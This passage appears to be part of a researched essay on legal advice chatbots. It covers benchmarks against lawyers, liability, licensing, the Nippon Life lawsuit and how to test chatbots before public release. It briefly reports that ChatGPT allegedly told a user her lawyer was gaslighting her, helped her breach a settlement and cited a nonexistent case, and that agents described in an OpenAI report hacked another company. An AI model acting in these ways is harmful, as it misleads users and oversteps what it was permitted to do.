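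AI did better than a typical professor and about as well as the best. The professors varied widely. One won 51.15% of comparisons against the models and another won 2.96%. The share of their answers flagged as harmful ranged from 1.00% to 39.75%. Without the professor at 39.75%, the average would still be about 10% (if each professor counts equally), so one bad answerer doesn't explain it. But the professor at 1.00% had a lower rate than either model.

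"Harmful" in this study meant likely to mislead a student or hinder learning. The ratings don't measure the risks of legal advice to the public. A professor can correct a misleading answer at the next class, before it does the student any harm, but a tenant given a wrong deadline may lose her home. The results also don't show that students learn more from the AI answers, and the researchers call for randomised trials in real courses to find out.

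### Whether the human answers resembled real advice

A lawyer baseline depends on which lawyers are tested and the conditions they work under. *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (Hemrajani, 2025) compared five older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, with a single lawyer who had one year's experience. The case concerned a restaurant customer who found an insect in her drink. Law students rated the lawyer's case summary slightly below those of all five models. When they had to guess who had written the legal advice, 55% thought a person had written GPT-4's, and 48% thought a person had written the lawyer's.

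| | Vals AI | Nyarko and colleagues | Hemrajani |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answered | Lawyers from one US firm | 16 contract law professors | One lawyer with a year's experience |
| Time and research | Two weeks, any tool except generative AI | Brief answers, generally without research | Six hours per task, any resource except AI |
| Who judged | Lawyers and law librarians | The same professors | 50 advanced law students |

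Any of these could fairly be called a comparison with lawyers, but they set very different standards. The professors worked under the conditions of an office-hours chat, so their answers are a poor stand-in for advice that a lawyer has researched and checked. The lawyers in the Vals AI study had ample time but were writing for colleagues in private practice. Hemrajani deliberately chose a competent but inexperienced lawyer, and with only one, there is no way to tell how much a different lawyer would have changed the result.

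An AI's result can look very different depending on which people it is compared with. Hemrajani cites a critique of GPT-4's much-publicised success on the US bar exam, which found that the model's rank varied with the group of test-takers and fell to the 15th percentile on essays.

None of the three studies let the human question a client. Vals AI sent the lawyers the same questions as the products and answered no follow-ups. This makes the comparison even, but it keeps the lawyers from doing much of what they are good at. Suppose the tenant emails her one-line question to a housing lawyer, who replies, "Don't move out. Send me a photo of the notice and call me tonight." This may be the best possible reply, but it meets none of the ten criteria in the rubric for her question.

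After replying, the lawyer reads the notice, learns about the $700 in a phone call, files the response before Wednesday, negotiates with the landlord and speaks for the tenant at the hearing. A chatbot can read a photo of the notice and draft a response, but the tenant would still have to argue her own case. She may be much better off with the lawyer even if the chatbot's written answer is better.

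A fairer baseline for public advice would be the scores of legal aid lawyers who held the same conversations as the models. The Access to Justice Benchmark would suit this comparison because its simulated user could answer a lawyer's questions as readily as a model's. Vals AI doesn't appear to have published any such scores. If the lawyers averaged 95% under the same marking, a pass mark of 80% would look lenient, but if they averaged 70%, either the pass mark would look too strict or the rubrics would look faulty.

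### The argument from unmet need

The tenant can't get a lawyer before Monday, and perhaps not then, so a comparison with lawyers may set the wrong standard for her. Many people defend legal chatbots on this ground. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Many people with a legal problem cannot get a lawyer.
2. Without a chatbot, these people would have no help.
3. Imperfect guidance leaves a person better off than no help.
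4. Therefore, letting the public use chatbots for legal questions does more good than harm.

The first premise is secure, even if the Legal Services Corporation's 92% includes many problems for which nobody sought a lawyer.

Fewer people than it seems have nowhere else to turn for help. In the JUSTICE survey, only 6% of those who used a chatbot for a dispute relied on it alone. People also have court websites, charities, relatives and search engines, some of which are good. Legal aid groups funded by the Legal Services Corporation turn away about half of eligible requests and give at least some help with the other half. If a tenant qualifies and a chatbot's confident answer persuades her not to phone one of these groups, she may lose an even chance of free help.

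The third premise is the weakest, because a wrong step can forfeit a right that a person would have kept by doing nothing. In some US states, making a payment on a debt that is too old to sue over can make the debt enforceable again. A chatbot that recommends a small payment "to show good faith" could harm someone who would otherwise have ignored a letter demanding payment.

Filing a document can also forfeit a right. In US federal courts, a defendant whose first response doesn't object to improper delivery of the court papers generally loses that objection, and many state courts have similar rules. If the tenant's landlord never delivered the papers properly, a polished response drafted by a chatbot could forfeit her best defence by omitting the objection. If she had filed nothing, she would probably have lost by default, but she might have been able to get the judgment set aside.

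These examples show that imperfect guidance can be worse than none, but they don't show how often it is, and there is little research that could. *A Research Agenda for Justice Technology* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that the literature has largely failed to establish whether justice technology works for the people it is meant to serve. Jones (2026), in *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*, reports on a review which found that organisations using AI in the justice system measure efficiency but not whether people get help with their legal problems.

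### How much lost help would cancel the benefit

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because it concerns the whole public and the premises cover only people who would otherwise have no help. Others might have seen a lawyer but now use a chatbot instead. As an invented example, suppose that a third of tenants keep their homes without help, half do with a chatbot, and 80% do with a legal aid lawyer. Suppose also that all 100 tenants in a town start using only the chatbot.

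| Tenants who would have had legal aid | Homes kept without the chatbot | Homes kept with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 38 | 50 |
| 40 of 100 | 52 | 50 |

The chatbot saves 12 homes in the first row, but in the second, two more tenants lose their homes than would without it. At these rates, it does more harm than good once it replaces legal aid for more than about 36 of the 100 tenants. If only 40% of its users kept their homes, that threshold would fall to about 14.

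The JUSTICE survey gives some indication of the size of this effect. Chatbot users were 11 percentage points less likely than other people with a dispute to have gone to a solicitor. If chatbots caused that whole difference, they would have replaced a solicitor for about 11 users in every 100, which is below both limits. They may have caused little of it, since people who can't afford a solicitor have more reason to try a chatbot. The survey also covers all kinds of dispute in the UK, so it doesn't show what happens to American tenants.

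### The reply from defenders of chatbots

Defenders of the argument can reply that doing nothing forfeits rights too. If the tenant files nothing by Wednesday, she may lose without a hearing, whatever defences she had. Even a mediocre answer would probably leave her better off if it got her to file on time, despite a small risk that it omits something important.

They can also answer that a chatbot doesn't have to compete with free help. It could give the tenant the name and opening hours of her local legal aid office before it explains anything else. This is a good answer in principle, but the 23 systems did worst at naming a specific local service. Better referrals also wouldn't create more lawyers. If the office is full, sending more people there lengthens the queue, and the people it turns away will go back to the chatbot.

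Both sides are right, but about different legal problems. For a defendant with a deadline, doing nothing is usually one of the worst choices, so guidance doesn't have to be very good to improve on it. For someone with a very old debt, doing nothing may be safe, so guidance has to be good to be worth having. The same is true for someone considering a hopeless lawsuit that would cost $405 to file. The argument from unmet need could therefore justify letting a chatbot explain how to respond to an eviction case without justifying its advice on whether to pay a debt collector, and a single score for all legal questions can't distinguish between these uses.

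The standard also rises as free chatbots improve. A company that releases a system meeting 60% of the criteria can't defend it as better than nothing if the tenant already has free access to one that meets 76%, because switching to the new system would give her worse answers.

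## Who is answerable when public advice is wrong

Suppose ChatGPT tells the tenant that her response is due on Friday, when the real deadline is Wednesday. On Thursday the court rules against her by default. If a lawyer had given her the wrong date, she could complain to the body that disciplines lawyers in her state and sue for negligence. But she has no regulator of legal services to turn to about ChatGPT, and the terms she accepted when she signed up allow her to claim very little.

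### What a client has and a chatbot user lacks

| Protection | Client of a US lawyer | Client of a solicitor in England and Wales | US user of ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | From the state | From the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) | None for legal work |
| Standard of care | That of a reasonably competent lawyer | That of a reasonably competent solicitor | Service comes "as is" |
| Compensation | Lawyer generally cannot limit liability in advance | Compulsory insurance | At most $100 or a year's fees, whichever is greater |
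| Complaints | State disciplinary body | Legal Ombudsman and SRA | OpenAI, then arbitration or small claims court |
| Confidentiality | Professional duty and legal privilege | Professional duty and legal privilege | OpenAI's privacy policy |

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) sets the cap. If the tenant uses the free version and loses $5,000, she can claim only $100. The terms also require her to accept that she uses the answers at her "sole risk". These limits apply only as far as the law allows, so a court might refuse to enforce them, but she would have to bring a claim to find out.

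A tenant in London would have a stronger claim over the same wrong answer. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which also cover the UK, carry the same warning about accuracy. But OpenAI promises consumers there "reasonable skill and care", accepts responsibility for reasonably foreseeable losses, and lets them sue in their local courts. The $100 cap applies only to business users.

A client whose lawyer makes a mistake can also get no compensation. Most US states don't require lawyers to carry malpractice insurance, and a client who sues has to show that the mistake changed the result. If the tenant owed all the rent and had no defence, she might have lost her home even if she had filed on time. She would have the same difficulty proving that the mistake changed the result in a claim against OpenAI.

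### Where information becomes unlicensed advice

US states allow only licensed lawyers to practise law, with some exceptions, and many define the practice of law broadly. In Illinois it includes preparing court papers and "all advice to clients" on legal matters, according to a court ruling that the insurer Nippon Life (2026) cites in its complaint against OpenAI. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) explains that people may represent themselves, but an unlicensed friend who advised them on a lawsuit would break the law.

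These restrictions were once much looser in some states. Kalish notes that an 1842 law in New Hampshire gave every citizen over 21 the right to practise. But a year earlier, the Illinois Supreme Court had refused to accept a court document signed by an unlicensed agent, saying the rule protected people from the mistakes of "pretenders". Corporations later began to compete with lawyers for legal work, and in 1917 Illinois banned them from providing legal services. The rules may therefore protect lawyers' business as well as the public.

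Anyone may usually publish general legal information. In 1967 New York's highest court allowed the sale of *How to Avoid Probate!*, a book of forms and instructions, because its author was not advising any particular reader. Software that responds to a person's facts is harder to classify. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas ruled that selling Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people choose and fill in legal forms, amounted to practising law without a licence. Within months the Texas legislature exempted such software if it carried a clear notice that it was no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court set the ruling aside.

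A chatbot can move from general legal information to legal advice within a single conversation. It might tell a tenant the general time limit in her state, then tell her to file by Wednesday, and then draft her response. If a friend did the same for her in Illinois, drafting the response would almost certainly count as practising law, and telling her when to file probably would too.

Limiting a chatbot to information rather than advice therefore makes its answers less useful. Benchmarks such as LexPilot and SG-LegalClarify reward a model for asking about missing facts and applying the law to them. To stay clear of the rules, a developer could have the chatbot give only general statements, but then the tenant would have to work out the deadline herself and could easily miscount the days.

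In England and Wales, only authorised people may carry out certain "reserved" activities, such as conducting litigation, but giving legal advice isn't one of them. An unlicensed chatbot may therefore advise a tenant in London, as long as nobody presents it as a solicitor.

### Nippon Life's case against OpenAI

Nippon Life filed the lawsuit that tests these rules most directly, after an opponent used ChatGPT in a case against it. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim with the company in January 2024 and given up any further claims. A year later her lawyer told her the case could not be reopened. According to Nippon Life, she uploaded the lawyer's reply to ChatGPT and asked whether the lawyer was gaslighting her. ChatGPT answered yes, and she fired her lawyers and used it to draft a motion to reopen the case.

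The court denied the motion in February 2025, but Dela Torre made dozens of other filings in that case and a second one. One filing cited *Carr v. Gateway*, a case that does not exist. Nippon Life sued OpenAI in March 2026 for inducing a breach of the settlement, assisting an abuse of the courts and practising law without a licence. It wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages and an order to stop OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

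OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss Nippon Life's lawsuit. It argued that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, 2026), and that Nippon Life should direct its complaint at people who misuse the chatbot (Law360, *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al*, 2026). The case was still pending when Kalish wrote about it on 9 October 2026.

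Kalish accuses OpenAI of taking inconsistent positions, because it calls ChatGPT a helpful tool for access to justice but also argues that a text predictor can't have the knowledge or intent that Nippon Life alleges. The two claims are compatible, since a self-help book can be useful without having any intent. But the argument about intent addresses only part of the lawsuit. Inducing a breach of contract requires intent, while the licensing claim, as Nippon Life presents it, depends on what service OpenAI supplied and whether it had a licence.

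Nippon Life replies that the intent that matters is that of OpenAI, which trained the model and monitored its use. It also cites a report in which OpenAI described agents that hacked into another company as "hyperfocused" on a goal. That report shows at most that a model can pursue a goal persistently, not that OpenAI wanted Dela Torre to break her settlement. According to the complaint, she had told her lawyer that she wanted to challenge the settlement before she consulted ChatGPT, so the chatbot may have made the breach much easier without giving her the idea.

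Nippon Life relied on an Illinois statute originally written for unlicensed individuals, although Kalish thinks the 1917 ban on corporations practicing law is the obvious fit. OpenAI could therefore win without the court deciding whether that ban covers chatbots.

Even a complete victory for Nippon Life would do little for someone like the tenant, because the insurer would recover its costs and the person who followed the bad advice would get nothing. The order against OpenAI could also take away legal help from people in Illinois who benefit from it.

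A medical case uses the same theory and is closer to her situation because the user's family sued. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued in California, alleging that ChatGPT effectively practised medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication.

### Whether a disclaimer can shift responsibility

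On 29 October 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* began to prohibit the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. In *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, the law firm Baker Donelson advised that ChatGPT would work as before and that the revisions were essentially an attempt to limit liability.

OpenAI has since reworded this clause. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, prohibits "building or offering AI tools that provide others with tailored advice" of this kind without a professional. The tenant who asks about her own eviction does not appear to break this rule, but a company that used OpenAI's models to build an eviction adviser without involving a lawyer would. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) doesn't list the rewording, so it may have happened earlier.

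OpenAI's terms still require users to evaluate answers for accuracy and not to treat them as a substitute for professional advice. Brenda Leong, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, argues that people have some responsibility to understand that a machine isn't their lawyer. Her point is reasonable but limited, because the tenant can know that ChatGPT isn't a lawyer and still have no way to tell that "Friday" is wrong.

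Courts have differed on whether a warning protects the company. In 2025 a Georgia court rejected a radio host's defamation claim over an accusation that ChatGPT had invented. The journalist who received the accusation had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, checked the accusation and did not believe it. In 2024, however, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave the passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct rule, but the tribunal held that the passenger had no reason to trust one part of the airline's website over another.

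The tenant is more like the passenger, because she believed the answer and acted on it. But Air Canada was selling the ticket and knew its own rules, so it had a weaker case for escaping responsibility than OpenAI would have. A warning should also count for more when it flags a particular doubt the user can check than when it is a general notice that appears with every answer.

A cap on compensation also affects how much a developer has to gain by preventing errors. Suppose a million tenants a year ask a chatbot about their deadlines, 2% get the wrong date, and a tenth of those lose $5,000 because of it:

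1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.1 × $5,000 = $10 million

With liability capped at $100 each, the developer would owe these 2,000 tenants at most $200,000. Spending $1 million to prevent the errors would be worthwhile for the tenants but would lose the developer money, ignoring any damage to its reputation. Full liability would correct this incentive, but a developer that had to pay everyone it harmed and earned nothing from the people it helped might stop answering legal questions altogether.

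### Whether the conversation stays private

A client can normally refuse to reveal confidential discussions with a lawyer because they are privileged. Two US rulings from February 2026 reached different results for conversations with chatbots. In *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge in New York ruled that a criminal defendant's conversations with Claude were not privileged. The judge reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, that the defendant could not reasonably expect confidentiality under Anthropic's privacy policy, and that his lawyers had not told him to use Claude.

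In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a self-represented plaintiff hand over information about her use of ChatGPT. The judge relied on the work product rule, which protects material people prepare for litigation. Neither ruling binds other courts. If the tenant tells a chatbot that her brother lives with her and isn't on the lease, her landlord may be able to obtain that message. The result could depend on whether she was already preparing for a court case.

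Other people may see the conversation too. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports on a proposed class action by two ChatGPT users, who allege that workers at outside companies review conversations without users' consent. Whether or not the allegations are true, a tenant who fears that a stranger might read her messages could leave out a fact that the advice depends on.

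### DoNotPay's claims and Garfield's licence

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has acted against DoNotPay over how the company advertised its AI legal help. DoNotPay promoted its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had neither tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer nor hired lawyers to check its accuracy. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations (ABA Journal, *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*).

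The FTC made the order final in January 2025. DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and it may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has enough evidence. Members of the public had asked the FTC to go further and require audits before and after release and warnings about inaccurate advice. The FTC declined in its replies, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* (2025), because the company already needed competent and reliable evidence for any claim about performance.

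The order therefore requires a company to test its chatbot's advice only if it makes claims about the quality of that advice. A company under such an order could probably advertise a benchmark score it had achieved, but it would need much better evidence to say that its chatbot was as good as a lawyer.

The SRA took a different approach with Garfield.Law, which helps businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. The SRA describes Garfield.Law as the first purely AI-based firm it has authorised. Its *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* dates the licence to 14 March 2025 and names Philip Young, an authorised solicitor, as head of legal practice.

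The SRA told The Global Legal Post (*Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm*) that Garfield.Law's system may not propose case law and acts only when the client approves a step. The firm also says it does not advise on the merits of a case. Named solicitors remain accountable for the firm's standards, and it must carry insurance, according to Solicitors Journal's *SRA approves first AI-driven law firm*. The Law Gazette describes the case law ban and the client approval requirement as conditions the SRA set during an eight-month approval process. But a client would not find them on the public register, where the terms are general ones for licensed firms and don't mention AI.

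A regulator can make somebody answerable for an AI legal service without first deciding whether the underlying model is safe for every use. The SRA did this when it licensed Garfield.Law, a firm with a narrow purpose and a responsible solicitor. This would be much harder with a general chatbot, which might answer questions about debt, divorce and recipes. Garfield.Law serves creditors, so someone in the tenant's position is more likely to receive one of its letters than to use it.

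### State bills and European law

US state legislators have tried two ways of applying licensing rules to chatbots. One regulates what a chatbot claims to be. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars AI systems from implying that they hold a healthcare licence. A similar law for legal services would not help the tenant if the chatbot never presented itself as a lawyer.

The other approach is to regulate what the chatbot does. New York's Senate Bill S7263, as introduced in 2025, would make a chatbot's owner liable for harm from a substantive answer that would count as unauthorised practice if a person gave it. The owner could not avoid liability just by telling users that they were talking to a machine. The bill would give the tenant a claim of her own, which the Nippon Life case does not. But the breadth of the practice rules would also matter much more, because a developer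 would risk a lawsuit every time a chatbot applied the law to someone's facts.

The EU AI Act imposes extra duties, such as risk management and human oversight, on AI uses on its high-risk list. The entry on justice covers systems that help judges research and apply the law, and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. It doesn't cover a chatbot that tells a tenant how to respond to an eviction. Providers of such chatbots still have to make clear that people are dealing with an AI, but that wouldn't show a tenant that the chatbot had given the wrong deadline.

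The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and doesn't require an injured person to prove fault. It covers harm such as injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss. A person who lost a claim worth €5,000 because of bad legal advice would therefore need another legal basis for compensation.

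### Restrict, license or permit

Nippon Life wants to restrict legal advice to licensed providers, and the largest group in YouGov's poll took a similar view. The best argument for this is that the public can't judge the quality of the advice it gets. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* warns that AI documents may look sophisticated but contain significant errors. Under licensing, a competent person can catch those errors before they reach the court and do harm. But a ban would not supply the missing lawyers, so on Friday evening the tenant would be left with general information to apply herself.

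The SRA licenses AI services with conditions. *Safeguards essential in era of AI-driven law* (Law Society of Ireland, 2025) reports that the Law Society of England and Wales, which represents solicitors, called Garfield.Law's authorisation a milestone but insisted on safeguards and on solicitors' accountability. Licensing can match the conditions to the risk, for instance by forbidding a system to cite cases, and it gives clients an insured firm to claim against. However, a provider can often avoid it. Garfield.Law needed authorisation to conduct litigation, but in England a chatbot that only gives advice does not need a licence.

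A third option is to permit legal advice from chatbots, require honest disclosure, and make providers pay for the harm they cause. OpenAI supports only part of this. It defends public access and warns users about errors, but it disputes liability and caps what US users can claim. The FTC's order against DoNotPay enforces honesty about performance. The argument for adding liability is that it keeps help available to people who can't get a lawyer and gives developers a reason to fix the errors that harm users most.

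But compensation would come after the tenant had lost her home. To get it, she would have to discover the mistake, keep the conversation, and prove that the right date would have changed the result. She asked a chatbot because she had no lawyer, and she would be making her claim against a company with good ones.

These weaknesses suggest that the rules should depend on the kind of help. A chatbot that explains a deadline and links to the court's page could remain open to everyone, with its provider liable if a user reasonably relies on a wrong date. A service that files documents or negotiates on someone's behalf could need a licence, insurance and a named lawyer, because its mistakes can forfeit the user's rights before the user can check its work. A chatbot that recommends a choice, such as paying the landlord or fighting the eviction, falls between these two and is the hardest case. Requiring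 a licence for it would protect some tenants from bad advice but leave others without any advice.

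## What evidence would justify release to the public

Compensation comes after the harm, so it also matters what a provider has to show before it offers a legal chatbot to the public. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), a University of Cambridge review commissioned by the Nuffield Foundation, identified 45 AI tools in use or in development in and around the UK justice system. Seven had a public evaluation, one had an evaluation under way, and 37 had none. Of the 27 live tools, 22 had no public evaluation, though some providers may have tested their tools privately. The count includes only tools that organisations have formally announced or adopted, and the review discusses people's own use of chatbots such as ChatGPT separately.

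Few of the seven evaluations were independent. Government bodies assessed government tools in three, a vendor commissioned one, and academics carried out the other three. Sargeant found no UK study of what happened to people after an AI tool helped advise on or decide their case.

### An assurance case for eviction deadlines

Engineers who need to show that a railway or a nuclear plant is safe often write an assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The same method could work for a legal chatbot with a narrow purpose. Imagine that a legal aid group wants to offer an assistant that tells tenants in one state when they have to respond to an eviction case. (The assistant and its targets are invented.)

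The case for release starts with a claim that evidence could prove wrong. One such claim is that the assistant makes a serious error in fewer than one conversation in 10,000, whereas "the assistant is reliable" is too vague to test.

The assistant may tell a tenant whether a paper comes from a landlord or a court, give the last day to respond, link to the court's page, and name the legal aid office for the tenant's county. It may not recommend paying or contesting, draft a response, or answer questions about other states. If it can't identify the paper, it gives the court clerk's phone number instead of a date. Each exclusion removes a kind of error the group would otherwise have to test for.

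The group then ranks the possible harms, and counts the first three as serious errors:

| Error | What it could do to the tenant |
|---|---|
| Gives a date that is too late, or says no response is needed | She loses by default |
| Says the deadline has passed when it hasn't | She gives up a case she could still defend |
| Treats a landlord's notice as a court order | She moves out when she could have stayed |
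| Gives a date that is too early | She rushes and may leave out the $700 she paid |
| Gives no date | She loses time and has to phone the court |

The argument itself has six steps, and each needs different evidence:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The assistant's rules are correct | A housing lawyer and the court confirm every deadline, including the effect of holidays and of how the papers arrived |
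| It gets the facts it needs | Tests on real tenants' messages and photos, with names removed |
| It gives the right date for those facts | Repeated and reworded tests, marked against dates that lawyers worked out separately |
| Tenants understand the answer | Tenants explain afterwards what they have to do, where and by when |
| Tenants do better with it than without it | A trial against the court's own web page |
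| Someone notices errors and answers for them | A named organisation reviews conversations, handles complaints and accepts liability |

The group could make the third step much easier by using the model only to read the tenant's paper and leaving an ordinary program to count the days. The same facts would then always produce the same date.

Providers are least likely to have evidence for the fifth step. Sargeant found one relevant trial in progress. It tests Housing Helper, a chatbot that gives housing advice and drafts letters. The social enterprise Change Please is running the randomised trial with Southwark Council in London, King's College London and the Centre for Homelessness Impact, and expects results in spring 2027.

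Finally, the case states what would withdraw approval:

- The legislature or the courts change a deadline.
- The developer updates the underlying model, and the assistant has not yet passed the tests again.
- A reviewer confirms a serious error, and the group has not yet found and fixed the cause.
- Nobody has reviewed any conversations for a month.
- A year has passed since the last full review.

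The group should write these conditions before launch, because once it has spent a year building the assistant, it will have strong reasons to explain away the first serious error.

### How many tests a rare error requires

Suppose the assistant completes n tests without a serious error. If its true error rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

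(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Tests without a serious error | Upper bound on the error rate | Errors per million answers at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 252 | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The first row is for a test of 252 scenarios, the number behind the published results of the Access to Justice Benchmark. Even if a chatbot made no serious errors on that test, its true rate of serious errors could be as high as 1.2%. It could also be far lower, but the test would be too small to tell. A chatbot that seriously misled one tenant in 1,000 would have a 78% chance of getting through all 252 scenarios without a serious error.

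Supporting the claim about the assistant therefore requires about 30,000 tests with no serious errors. If the assistant made one serious error, the group would need about 47,000 tests in total.

Running 30,000 test queries would cost about $165, based on a figure from Tom Martin, who developed a chatbot for Alaska's courts. He said in NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026) that 20 queries cost about 11 cents under one setup. Marking the answers would cost much more, because a lawyer who spent five minutes on each would need 2,500 hours. A deadline assistant is easier to mark because a program can compare most of its dates with a list of correct ones, but this would not work for advice on whether to fight an eviction.

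The group can't save money by asking 252 questions 120 times each. That would produce 30,240 answers, but a model that gets a question wrong may get it wrong every time, so the repeats are not independent tests. They measure how consistent the model's answers are, which is useful but doesn't support the claim about rare errors.

### Questions that the tests leave out

The bound also assumes that the test questions are a random sample of what tenants will ask. Suppose 5% of tenants receive their court papers in an unusual way that changes the deadline, and the tests include no such case. If the assistant gets the deadline wrong for a tenth of those tenants, its overall error rate is at least 0.5%, or 5,000 per million. That is 50 times the limit in the claim, and 30,000 error-free tests would not have revealed it.

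Location can create the same problem. *There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that state and local law both govern evictions in the US, so the right answer can differ between counties and change from year to year. It argues that a proper test might have to cover every county every year. In a state with 63 counties, a test of 252 questions has four per county. Answering all four correctly is consistent with an error rate of up to 53% in that county.

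The same researchers describe an X-ray model that scored 0.87 overall at detecting a collapsed lung, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.77 for patients who had not yet received a chest drain, the usual treatment, and whose lives depended on the diagnosis. A group testing a deadline assistant should likewise report separate results for tenants with the shortest deadlines and for those who write in another language.

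### Why approval expires

The assistant could start giving wrong dates without its owners changing anything. The state might shorten the deadline. If the assistant searches the web, it might find the court's page one day and a law firm's blog with the old deadline the next. The company that supplies the model might also replace it. Sargeant warns in a policy brief that general-purpose models change often, so "point-in-time assurance does not persist".

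Test questions also become less useful once researchers publish them, because developers may train new models on them, deliberately or by collecting text from the web. A model can then do well by reproducing memorized answers. If 100 of the 252 questions had been in its training data, only the other 152 would be evidence about new questions, and the upper bound after a run with no failures would rise from 1.2% to 2%.

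Testers can keep their questions private so that companies can't tailor their systems to them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has tested face recognition systems periodically since 1994 and, according to Guha and colleagues, uses private data for this reason. But outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes or bias. A tester who sends the questions to a company's chatbot also reveals them to the company, which might keep them. Publishing a sample and regularly replacing the rest would reduce both problems.

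The group wouldn't have to repeat all its work after every change. If the legislature changed the deadline from ten days to five, the evidence that tenants understand the assistant's wording would probably still hold, but the lawyers would have to check the rules again. After a model update, the legal check would still be valid, but the group would have to rerun the tests.

### How Alaska and Nevada tested court chatbots

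Alaska's courts released the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) in January 2026 to help people with probate, the court process for distributing a dead person's property. The *February 17th, 2026, Court Leader’s Advantage Podcast Episode* describes the testing. The team wrote 91 questions, recorded AVA's answers, and judged how accurate and clear they were. The company LawDroid then used the results to improve AVA.

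Running and marking all 91 questions took too long, so the team cut the list to 16, according to NBC News, or 15, according to the podcast. The list included questions AVA had answered wrongly, complicated questions, and basic ones that people might often ask. After a perfect result on a random sample of 91 questions, the true error rate could still be as high as 3.2%, and with 16 questions it could be as high as 17%. Even these bounds would be too optimistic for AVA, because the team had already used the questions to correct it. The short list is better suited to checking whether an update has broken something that used to work.

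The testing still changed the project. AVA referred people looking for legal help to the alumni network of Alaska's law school, but Alaska has no law school. Test users complained about AVA's condolences because they had already received enough of them. Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, told NBC News that AVA needed to be "100% accurate", but no number of tests could prove that it was. She had hoped AVA would match the help that court staff give, but the team scaled back that goal because of inaccurate and incomplete answers. The project was planned to take three months but took more than 15 months.

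The published limits of AVA, the Alaska Court System's virtual assistant, resemble the permitted uses in an assurance case. The court explains in *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)* that AVA can't give legal advice, predict results or review documents. AVA draws only on the court's web pages and links each answer to the pages it used. The court keeps transcripts and may invite outsiders to audit them, but it doesn't appear to have published an error rate.

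The *Audit Report for Nevada Self-Help Chatbot* (Porcaro, D'Antuono and colleagues, 2026) is an outside audit of the Nevada courts' chatbot for people with family law or probate cases. A law professor and students at Duke University rated the chatbot's answers in 1,462 real user sessions on a five-point scale, according to Duke Law's *Making AI Legal Self-Help Tools More Useful* (2026). About 46% of the answers were correct and included a next step the person could take. About 1% were harmful, meaning they were wrong or misleading and could hurt someone who followed them.

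Because these were real questions, the 1% is better evidence about public use than an error-free result on invented ones. It is a hundred times the limit claimed for the deadline assistant, although the two definitions of harm differ. A chatbot with a 1% rate of serious errors would have an 8% chance of completing 252 tests without making one. The auditors recommended that the Nevada chatbot get better at recognising high-risk situations and directing people to emergency services or child protection.

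### What Utah's complaints can show

Complaints are a cheaper way to monitor a service. In 2020 Utah's Supreme Court set up a regulatory sandbox, a pilot scheme that lets companies and people who aren't lawyers offer legal services under supervision. Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel (2025), in *An Interim Evaluation of Utah’s Legal Regulatory Sandbox*, report that providers had delivered 76,216 services by January 2024 and that consumers had made 14 complaints. Nine of these involved a harm that the sandbox defines: a bad legal result, a failure to exercise a legal right, or an unnecessary or inappropriate purchase. That is one harm complaint for every 8,468 services, or about 0.012%. (The evaluation gives the complaint rate as under 0.01%, which doesn't match its own counts.)

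Nine complaints is close to one per 10,000 services, but few of the people a service harms may complain. A tenant who loses her home after getting the wrong date may never find out that the date was wrong. If only one harmed client in 100 complained, nine complaints would mean 900 harmed clients, or 1.2% of services.

The sandbox's regulators also audited three providers and found no substantial harm. But Cornett and colleagues call the data on quality "extremely limited". Nobody systematically tracks comparable data for traditional legal services, so no one can tell whether the sandbox's clients fared better or worse than a law firm's. Reporting has since become less detailed, according to IAALS's *Utah Sandbox Evaluation*, although the pilot is authorised until August 2027 (Utah State Bar, *Utah Legal Services Innovation Office*).

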